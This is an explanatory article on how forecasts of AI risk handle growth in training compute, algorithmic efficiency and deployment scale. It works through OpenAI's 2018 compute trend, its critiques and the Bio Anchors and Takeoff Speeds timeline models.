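# Fixed assumptions about compute, efficiency and deployment in forecasts of AI risk

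## The three drivers and the ways forecasts hold them fixed

Forecasts of AI risk estimate when AI systems will be able to cause serious harm, who will be able to build or run such systems, and how often something will go wrong. Most of these estimates depend on three drivers, or quantities that raise or lower the risk over time, and all three have been changing very fast. Compute is the processing power that developers put into AI. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability each unit of compute produces. Deployment scale is how much people and organisations use the systems.

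Forecasters need a value for every driver in every future year, and they usually get one by holding something fixed. They assume that the driver stays at today's level, that it keeps growing at its recent rate, or that a single figure applies to every developer, task and model size.

### The drivers and their units

Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has multiplied by about five each year.

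The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only part of a developer's compute. Researchers first test ideas at smaller scale, and the FLOP they use for these tests are called experimental compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI's 2024 spending with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed what they paid for research compute. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. Final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments.

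Developers also need compute for inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Inference compute once mattered mainly because it limited how many users a developer could serve. It now also affects capability, because many recent models give better answers when they compute for longer before replying.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when half the compute reaches the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two ways of measuring improvement: how far the required compute falls for a fixed capability, and how far capability rises for a fixed amount of compute. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Bengio and colleagues cite 3x a year as the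 central estimate for language models, but the research behind it could not rule out any rate between 2x and 6x.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A developer with twice the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, uses the idea in an interactive model of when AI might transform the economy, and defines effective FLOP as the physical FLOP it would take to reach a given performance if algorithms had not improved.

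Deployment scale has no single unit. Forecasters count requests, users, running copies of a model, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In some countries over half the population used them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10%.

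### What each driver does to risk

Compute and algorithmic efficiency both affect when a dangerous capability arrives. A forecaster can estimate how much effective compute the capability requires and then when a developer will have that much. Epoch AI's interactive model does this for economically transformative AI, and the same method applies to other capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, such as accuracy on a test set, from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. The estimate of required compute is the weak point in these forecasts because a capability may appear abruptly even while performance rises smoothly with compute.

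Efficiency also changes who can afford a capability. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved. In their model, a large investor reaches a new capability first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, but by then the large investor has something stronger. A dangerous capability therefore starts with a few large investors, when oversight is easiest, and then spreads.

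How quickly an AI capability spreads depends on more than training cost. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. Someone who downloads such a model did not pay to train it, so the lag reflects developers' decisions to publish their models as well as falling costs.

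Deployment scale affects how often a system can fail. Suppose a system does something harmful in one request out of ten million. It would fail about once a day at ten million requests a day, and about a hundred times a day at a billion, even if the system itself didn't change. Developers may also lower the failure rate, and new users may raise it by making requests that nobody tried in testing.

### Three kinds of fixed assumption

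Some forecasts hold a driver constant. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of lecture notes for a forecasting course, calls this a zeroth-order approximation, which assumes that tomorrow will look like today. It works well for quantities that barely change, such as the share of social protection in US government spending. It failed for the number of free intensive-care beds in February 2020, because that number depended on Covid infections, which were climbing.

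Other forecasts assume a constant growth rate. The forecaster draws a line through recent data and extends it, which the lecture notes call a first-order approximation. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, a straight line means exponential growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the 2020 Biological Anchors forecast of when AI would match human abilities assumed roughly constant growth in effective compute. Such growth eventually reaches a limit. Tesla's revenue grew around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace it would have passed half of the US economy by 2035.

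A model can build the limit in. Epoch AI's interactive model passes its projections of training spending and algorithmic progress through the function

κ(v, l) = l · (1 − e^(−v/l)),

where v is the uncapped projection and l the highest value the modeller considers possible. While v is a tenth of l, the function returns almost exactly v. When v equals l it returns 63% of l, and however far v climbs the result never exceeds l. Growth starts out exponential and then fades. The modeller still has to guess l.

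The third simplification is to assign the same value to every developer, task or model size. A forecast can combine it with either of the other two, and it is easy to overlook because readers can mistake an average for a finding.

- **Developers.** Pilz and colleagues first assume that every actor keeps its compute investment constant, benefits equally from efficiency gains and uses only models it trained itself. They then relax each assumption, and the picture changes: large investors who raise their spending and keep their best algorithms secret extend their lead, while published model parameters let others skip the training cost altogether. The leaders differ among themselves as well. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.
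- **Tasks.** Epoch AI tracked the price of running models that reach a fixed score on six benchmarks. The price fell by anything from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The steepest falls were also the most recent, so they may not last.
- **Sizes of model.** Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with training compute. An efficiency rate estimated on very large models then overstates the gains open to a small developer. Their own models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so for frontier systems the result is an extrapolation.

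### The arithmetic of growth

If a quantity starts at X(0) and multiplies by a factor g every year, then after t years it stands at

X(t) = X(0) · g^t.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 · ln 2 / ln g months. At 2x a year it doubles in 12 months, at 4x in 6 months and at 10x in about 3.6 months. Conversely, a doubling time of T months means a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/T). According to Epoch AI's 2025 review, the installed stock of Nvidia computing power is doubling every 10 months, or growing about 2.3x a year.

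Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. With training compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 2x to 6x, effective compute grows 10x to 30x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits growth in physical compute into better hardware and larger investment, and gives a deliberately conservative estimate of 10x a year for those two factors and efficiency combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives over 10x a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, and likens overall progress in the best models to physical compute growing more than 30x a year. Two forecasts that refer to effective compute can therefore assume growth rates that differ by a factor of three.

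Multiplying the gains also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several algorithmic improvements one at a time, the product of the separate gains was 21.7x, but using all the improvements together in one model yielded a gain of 7.9x.

If the growth factor changes from year to year, the product of the yearly factors replaces the power: X(3) = X(0) · g₁ · g₂ · g₃. The table shows how one quantity, set to 1 today, changes over three years under different assumptions.

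| Assumption | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level stays fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth stays at 4x a year | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Growth falls from 4x to 3x to 2x | 1 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

Steady and slowing growth are indistinguishable after one year but differ by a factor of 2.7 after three. If the quantity is effective compute and a dangerous capability needs 20 times today's amount, a developer reaches it in about 2.2 years under steady growth, in about 2.7 years under slowing growth, and never if compute stays fixed. If the quantity is instead the number of requests to a system that fails once a week today, in three years the system fails 64 times a week under steady growth, 24 times under slowing growth, and still once if the number of requests stays fixed.

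A forecast that fits a single rate to the slowing series will still be too high if growth stays at its latest value of 2x a year. Average growth was about 2.9x a year (the cube root of 24), and one more year at that rate gives 69, whereas growth of 2x gives 48.

### Why forecasters simplify, and when it does no harm

The best argument for assuming a constant growth rate is that growth rates have often stayed constant. *From AGI to ASI* says extrapolation is feasible at all because compute has grown relatively steadily for a decade or more and algorithms have improved at a similarly steady pace. The lecture notes on first-order forecasting add that most people underestimate how long trends last.

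Data are also scarce. Jacob Steinhardt notes in introducing his forecasting course that complex statistical models and simulations can be useful when a forecaster has plenty of closely related data, but that such data are very limited in many real settings. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for algorithmic efficiency, where there is little information on improvements in training, inference and model design. Replacing one uncertain parameter with ten would make a model look more realistic, but would not necessarily improve its predictions.

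A single growth rate is also transparent. A reader who thinks 4x a year is too high can put in 3x and see how the forecast changes, which is much harder in a model where investment, research effort and efficiency all affect one another.

Forecasters also keep the current trend because they lack a better one to replace it. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that for frontier developers to keep scaling, the overall buildout of compute would have to accelerate, at a time when the industry's capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year. That is a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but a forecaster who includes one has to guess the year it will start and the rate of growth afterwards. Running the forecast with several guesses is more honest than choosing one, though it produces a range when readers often want a single date.

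Over a short enough period, the choice hardly matters. A quantity that grows 4x a year rises by only 12% in a month, so assuming a constant level is tolerable for a one-month forecast, but after six months the assumption is off by a factor of two. An error in the growth rate takes longer to show. A forecast that assumes 4x annual growth when the true rate is 3x overshoots by a third after one year and by more than a factor of four after five.

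Simplifying a driver is also harmless when the result barely depends on it. In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller varies an input across its plausible range, alone or together with others, and records how much the result changes. The modeller can then keep inputs with little effect fixed, but needs careful estimates and wide ranges for those with a large effect.

A capability that requires 1,000 times today's effective compute arrives in three years if effective compute grows 10x a year. If the true requirement is twice as high, the capability arrives less than four months later. If growth is 5x a year, half the assumed factor, it arrives more than fifteen months later.

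## OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000x. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a 7x increase over the same period. OpenAI summarised the trend as roughly a factor of ten each year.

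That rate did not last. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. Researchers disagreed for years about when growth had slowed and by how much, largely because they studied different models and dates.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI included only results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, count 15 systems in the analysis. The 300,000x increase runs from AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep neural networks popular in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

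Where a paper described its model fully, OpenAI counted the arithmetic:

training FLOP = add-multiplies per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data.

The factor of 2 is there because an add-multiply counts as two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass through the network and the backward pass, which adjusts the network and takes more computation. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion add-multiplies for a forward pass on each of 1.2 million images, and its training went through the full set of images 90 times, which comes to just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

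Where details were missing, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second, so this method again gives about 5 × 10^17 operations. The two methods did not always agree so closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

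OpenAI divided the history of training compute into four eras. Before 2012, few researchers trained on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but splitting the data across more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, larger training batches, automated searches over model designs and specialised chips raised this limit on parallelism, at least for some applications. Better chips contributed to the growth throughout, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Such a trend continues only while researchers find further ways to do this and someone pays for the chips.

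OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years" with enough economic incentive, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but cautioned that past trends could not show when. In an addendum with results back to 1959, it reported a doubling time of about two years until 2012, which meant the growth rate had already changed abruptly once. But OpenAI offered no slower alternative, so anyone estimating compute for 2022 or 2026 had only one rate to extend.

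### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used it to argue that human-level AI might be near. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog, thought the same data were more naturally read as evidence against this. People had already seen how much AI improved after 2012, so if that improvement took far more compute than they had realised, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they had thought.

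An increase of 300,000x is about 18 doublings, while the 7x increase that Moore's law would have given is slightly under three. Someone who had assumed that compute was following Moore's law, and who credited compute with all the progress in AI, would have to cut the estimated gain per doubling to less than a sixth of its original value.

Faster growth is also harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level, unless something major changed. He compared AI with drug development, where people treat rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

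He acknowledged one opposing argument, that if some fixed amount of compute is nearly enough for human-level AI, faster growth brings the date closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. He doubted that anyone could defend every step of it.

Garfinkel was right that the growth rate was unsustainable, but his expectation of disappointing progress has proved less accurate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the performance gains in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale, and those gains continued after compute growth had slowed.

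### What the trend would have cost

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. It priced compute at Google's cloud rates and assumed at first that prices would stay constant and chips would never run out.

If the trend had continued, the largest model would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. It would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the US gross domestic product by June 2026.

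Lohn and Musser then relaxed both assumptions, and it made little difference. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026; if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Chip supply would run out sooner. By December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Because compute on this trend grows more than tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated chip supply would move that date by no more than a year.

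They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with 20,000 on the trendline. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Later data confirmed the break from OpenAI's 2018 trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a training run on the trendline would have used more than 70 times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

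Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They underestimated how much compute could still grow. A developer who cannot sustain 10x growth a year may still manage 4x or 5x.

### One slowing trend or two separate trends

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. The yearly factors below follow from the doubling times they estimated.

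| Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months | 1.5x |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary scale | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Very large | 9.9 months | 2.3x |

None of these doubling times is close to 3.4 months. But when Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to September 2012 through December 2017, close to the period OpenAI had studied, they got 3.7 months. OpenAI's figure was therefore about right for those years, and the dispute was over later years.

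On one reading, training compute followed a single trend that slowed, doubling every 3.7 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards. On the other, a separate group of very large models split off in late 2015, when companies began to spend far more than earlier trends suggested. Ordinary models would then have kept growing at much the same rate, and OpenAI's steep line would have come from mixing the two groups.

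Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second reading, partly because a single steep trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. They acknowledged that they had first picked out the very large models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, but with fewer than 20 very large models in the main analysis, they were not confident that the groups were distinct.

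The choice of growth rate strongly affected forecasts. Over the four years from 2022, training compute would grow about 1,600x if it doubled every 4.5 months, about 29x if it doubled every 9.9 months, and 625x if it grew 5x a year.

### How the choice of models and dates can create a break

Much of the confusion comes from AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used far more compute than other systems of 2017. Such outliers make growth look faster when they come at the end of a data series and slower when they come near the beginning. Epoch AI found in 2024 that frontier compute had grown 4.2x a year since 2018 without the two programs and 3.3x with them. It preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

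Comparing pairs of models shows how much the endpoints matter. The figures here come from OpenAI's and Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 300,000x | 12x |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | GPT-4 (2023) | about 150x | 2.5x |
| GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | 70x | 4.6x |
| AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4 (2023) | about 45 million x | 5.4x |

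Someone who reads only the first two rows sees growth collapse in 2017. The last row hides any change at all.

Splitting a series in two can also lead forecasters to overestimate long-run growth if they look only at the two slopes and ignore a drop between the trend lines. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, compute doubled every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. Overall growth is slower than in either part because the first line ends at 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. Without the very large models, the drop is only about fivefold.

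Training compute for a group of models can also grow quickly because the group is catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models rose 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Language models started out small, and after the largest of them reached the overall frontier around mid-2020, their growth slowed to about 5x a year. Extrapolating the 9.5x rate would have assumed that the catch-up growth would continue.

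Other choices have little effect on the estimate. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown between 5.1x and 5.5x a year since 2010, whether it defined the frontier as the 5 largest models at any time or the 20 largest.

Epoch AI also checked its rates against models that came later. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 gives 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release, and 5x gives 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two. But a forecaster in mid-2020 could not have known to use those rates. Data up to then showed growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which would have put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

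### Frontier training compute today

Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year for frontier language models has a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Over the eight years from 2018 to 2026, compute would grow about 390,000 times at that rate and 100 million times at OpenAI's 10x a year, which is 256 times as much. At 5x a year, growth of 100 million times would take about 11.4 years, so a forecast made in 2018 with OpenAI's rate would have predicted it almost three and a half years too early.

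The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may have gone unreported, since many developers no longer publish enough detail to calculate compute directly. For some models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Even as frontier training compute grows, each new flagship model also no longer necessarily uses more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute by about 100x with each full generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern.

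Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Post-training, which follows pretraining, had usually used about a hundredth as much compute. New methods for training models to reason, developed around September 2024, made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves what had previously required $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and competition gave OpenAI little time.

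OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company did not use less compute overall. The reduction was in compute for the final training run, which is what OpenAI's 2018 trend and its successors track.

The largest models were also no longer reliably the best. Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times. A forecaster who correctly predicted compute growth for the largest models would still have overestimated how much the most capable models used.

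Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Further increases would then cost as much as scaling up the whole run. It thought GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, but was less sure how long the return to faster growth would last.

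## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020 and its successor

To predict when transformative or dangerous AI will arrive from a trend in training compute, a forecaster must also estimate how much compute such AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors). She combined it with projections of spending, compute prices and algorithmic efficiency, and got a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

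In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged the forecast's central date about twenty years too late. Nobody had yet built the AI that Cotra was forecasting, so he checked the growth rates behind the date instead. Her rate for algorithmic efficiency was far too low.

### How the model produces a date

In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. To make the question calculable, she asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies were in use. She acknowledged that transformative AI might come earlier, for example through many specialised models, or later, if suitable training data ran short.

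A developer can afford the model in year Y if

R / A(Y) ≤ S(Y) · F(Y),

where R is the training compute the model would need with 2020 algorithms, A(Y) the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020, S(Y) the most anyone will spend on one training run, and F(Y) the FLOP that a dollar buys. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Cotra treated R as a probability distribution but used a single figure for the compute available in each year. The probability for a year is the share of the distribution that meets the condition.

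To estimate R, Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. That figure assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and does 1 to 10 FLOP each time. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolution's. A model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and would learn from about 10^13 data points.

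Multiplying 10^16 FLOP by 10^13 data points gives 10^29 FLOP, if each data point takes one second of the model's time. Some tasks take much longer to give useful feedback. A model learning to do scientific research might have to work for months before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra called this length of time the effective horizon and let it range from one second to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), with the compute requirement growing in proportion.

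She split the range into short, medium and long horizons and added three other ways of using biology to estimate R. The medians in this table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and the weights from Shah's summary. (Epoch AI gives the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
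| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

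The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra told Filan that her full distribution for R spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

Her projections for the other quantities were much simpler. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

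AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train, so a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. At Cotra's rate, a dollar would buy four times as much in 2025, and $1 billion would pay for 4 × 10^26 FLOP. This was a good forecast, since the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. On Cotra's inputs, a developer would spend about $180 billion by 2040 and get 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If efficiency had doubled every 2.5 years since 2020, that would achieve as much as 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is slightly more than the genome anchor requires but only 1/25 of what the medium-horizon anchor requires.

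With all anchors combined, Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### How Cotra chose the efficiency rate

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and recorded how much compute it had used. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute requirement had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

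Two other results pointed to similar rates. The running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. An older survey of six fields, which Cotra knew mostly second-hand, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She thought these figures probably overstated progress towards a transformative model. Researchers working on ImageNet could see directly whether a new method saved compute, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so savings would have to carry over from work on other systems. Researchers might also need to make separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She therefore lengthened the halving time from 16 months to between two and three years, which lowered efficiency growth to about 1.3–1.4x a year.

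Cotra acknowledged that this part of the forecast was weak. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she expected many readers to change the number. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that accompanied the draft, she described her estimates as still "very much in flux". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a critique from February 2022, pointed out that she had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, efficiency and spending.

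With her other inputs held constant, the table shows how the efficiency rate affects when a developer could afford the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP. It ignores the ceilings on spending and progress.

| Efficiency assumption | Growth per year | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate, halving every 2.5 years | 1.3x | 2044 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, halving every 16 months | 1.7x | 2039 |
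| The later central estimate for language models | 3x | 2032 |

The date in the last row requires an efficiency gain of almost six orders of magnitude, which is more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. If progress stopped after five orders of magnitude, the date would be about 2036. Her ceiling on efficiency gains would therefore have made the forecast date later even with the right growth rate.

Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap between her rate and 3x a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the ImageNet result, whose rate she applied to a very different task. Alexander attributes this part of the gap to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple savings, while there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier.

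### Forecast growth and measured growth

Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year. Alexander compares this with the 10.7x a year that Epoch AI's data later showed, which combines 3.6x growth in physical compute with 3.0x in efficiency. Physical compute alone thus grew as fast as Cotra had expected the two to grow combined.

The time needed to close a gap of n orders of magnitude at a growth factor of g a year is

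t = n / log₁₀ g.

Alexander estimates that the gap to be closed in Cotra's forecast was about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6x a year would close it in 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7x a year would close it in 11.7. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the arrival date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s.

Even the early 2040s are well before Cotra's median of 2052. One reason is that 3.6x is a single growth rate, while her forecast has at least two. Her inputs imply that effective compute grows roughly 5x to 7x a year until 2025, as spending on a training run rises to $1 billion from AlphaStar's $1 million, or from the $2 million to $8 million she thought unpublished runs might have cost. After 2025 they imply growth of only about 2.5x a year, the product of 1.41x from spending, 1.32x from cheaper compute and about 1.32x from better algorithms. At that rate, effective compute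 takes 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Growth slows further once spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s.

### Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model and its 2025 update

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor, the Takeoff Speeds model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute requirement but also modelled how AI would speed up AI research. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. His central estimate was four orders of magnitude, with another two needed to go from 1% to 20%.

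In Davidson's model, efficiency growth depends partly on how much research AI can do, so the modeller no longer fixes its rate in advance. But until AI can automate a substantial share of the work, it contributes little, and the model still depends on the growth rates the user enters.

John Crox updated those rates in 2025. He was interested in what he called "crunch time", the period between AI automating a small but significant share of economic tasks and automating all of them. Effective compute grew about 2.5x a year under the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, compared with about 12x in Epoch AI's data.

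Crox's figures differ from Alexander's 3.6x and 10.7x for separate reasons:

- **Forecast growth.** The 2.5x figure describes one set of starting values. In those settings, larger spending makes training compute grow about 1.9x a year, and modest improvements in chips and algorithms supply the rest. Alexander's 3.6x is a single summary rate for Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, and it is higher than Cotra's own inputs imply for the years after 2025.
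- **Measured growth.** Crox and Alexander both use 3x a year for efficiency. Crox combines it with growth of 4x to 5x in physical compute and rounds the result to about 12x. Alexander builds physical compute up from spending, prices and the length of training runs, and gets 3.6x.

The choice between the measured rates makes little difference, since a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 11.1 years to close at 12x per year and 11.7 years at 10.7x. The forecast rates are further apart, and closing the same gap takes 30 years at 2.5x, more than eight years longer than at 3.6x.

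Crox also changed the model's estimate of what AI could already do, assuming that systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausible range 1% to 10%). On that assumption, full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, rather than the 10^36 in the original settings. He ran the model with each change alone and then with both.

| Change to the model | Full automation of the economy |
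|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| New growth rates | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of present automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Epoch AI's numbers alone bring the date in Davidson's model forward only to late 2034. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in those numbers, but the rest of the change depends on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data. Crox's headline date of around 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some of which assume more automation today and some less.

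Crox thought developers would struggle to pay for continued growth, so in his central scenario growth in physical compute slows from 4x a year to 3x by 2027 and 2.5x by 2030, while efficiency growth slows from 3x a year to about 2.25x by the early 2030s. To set the rates year by year, he had to use a spreadsheet instead of the interactive model, and gave up most of the feedback from AI research that had distinguished Davidson's model from Cotra's.

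### Hobbhahn's criticism and growth rates that change

Three years earlier, Marius Hobbhahn had argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that the model was overconfident because the halving times for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency were "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Cotra had spread her compute requirement over more than twenty orders of magnitude, but her results did not show how much the dates depended on the growth rates.

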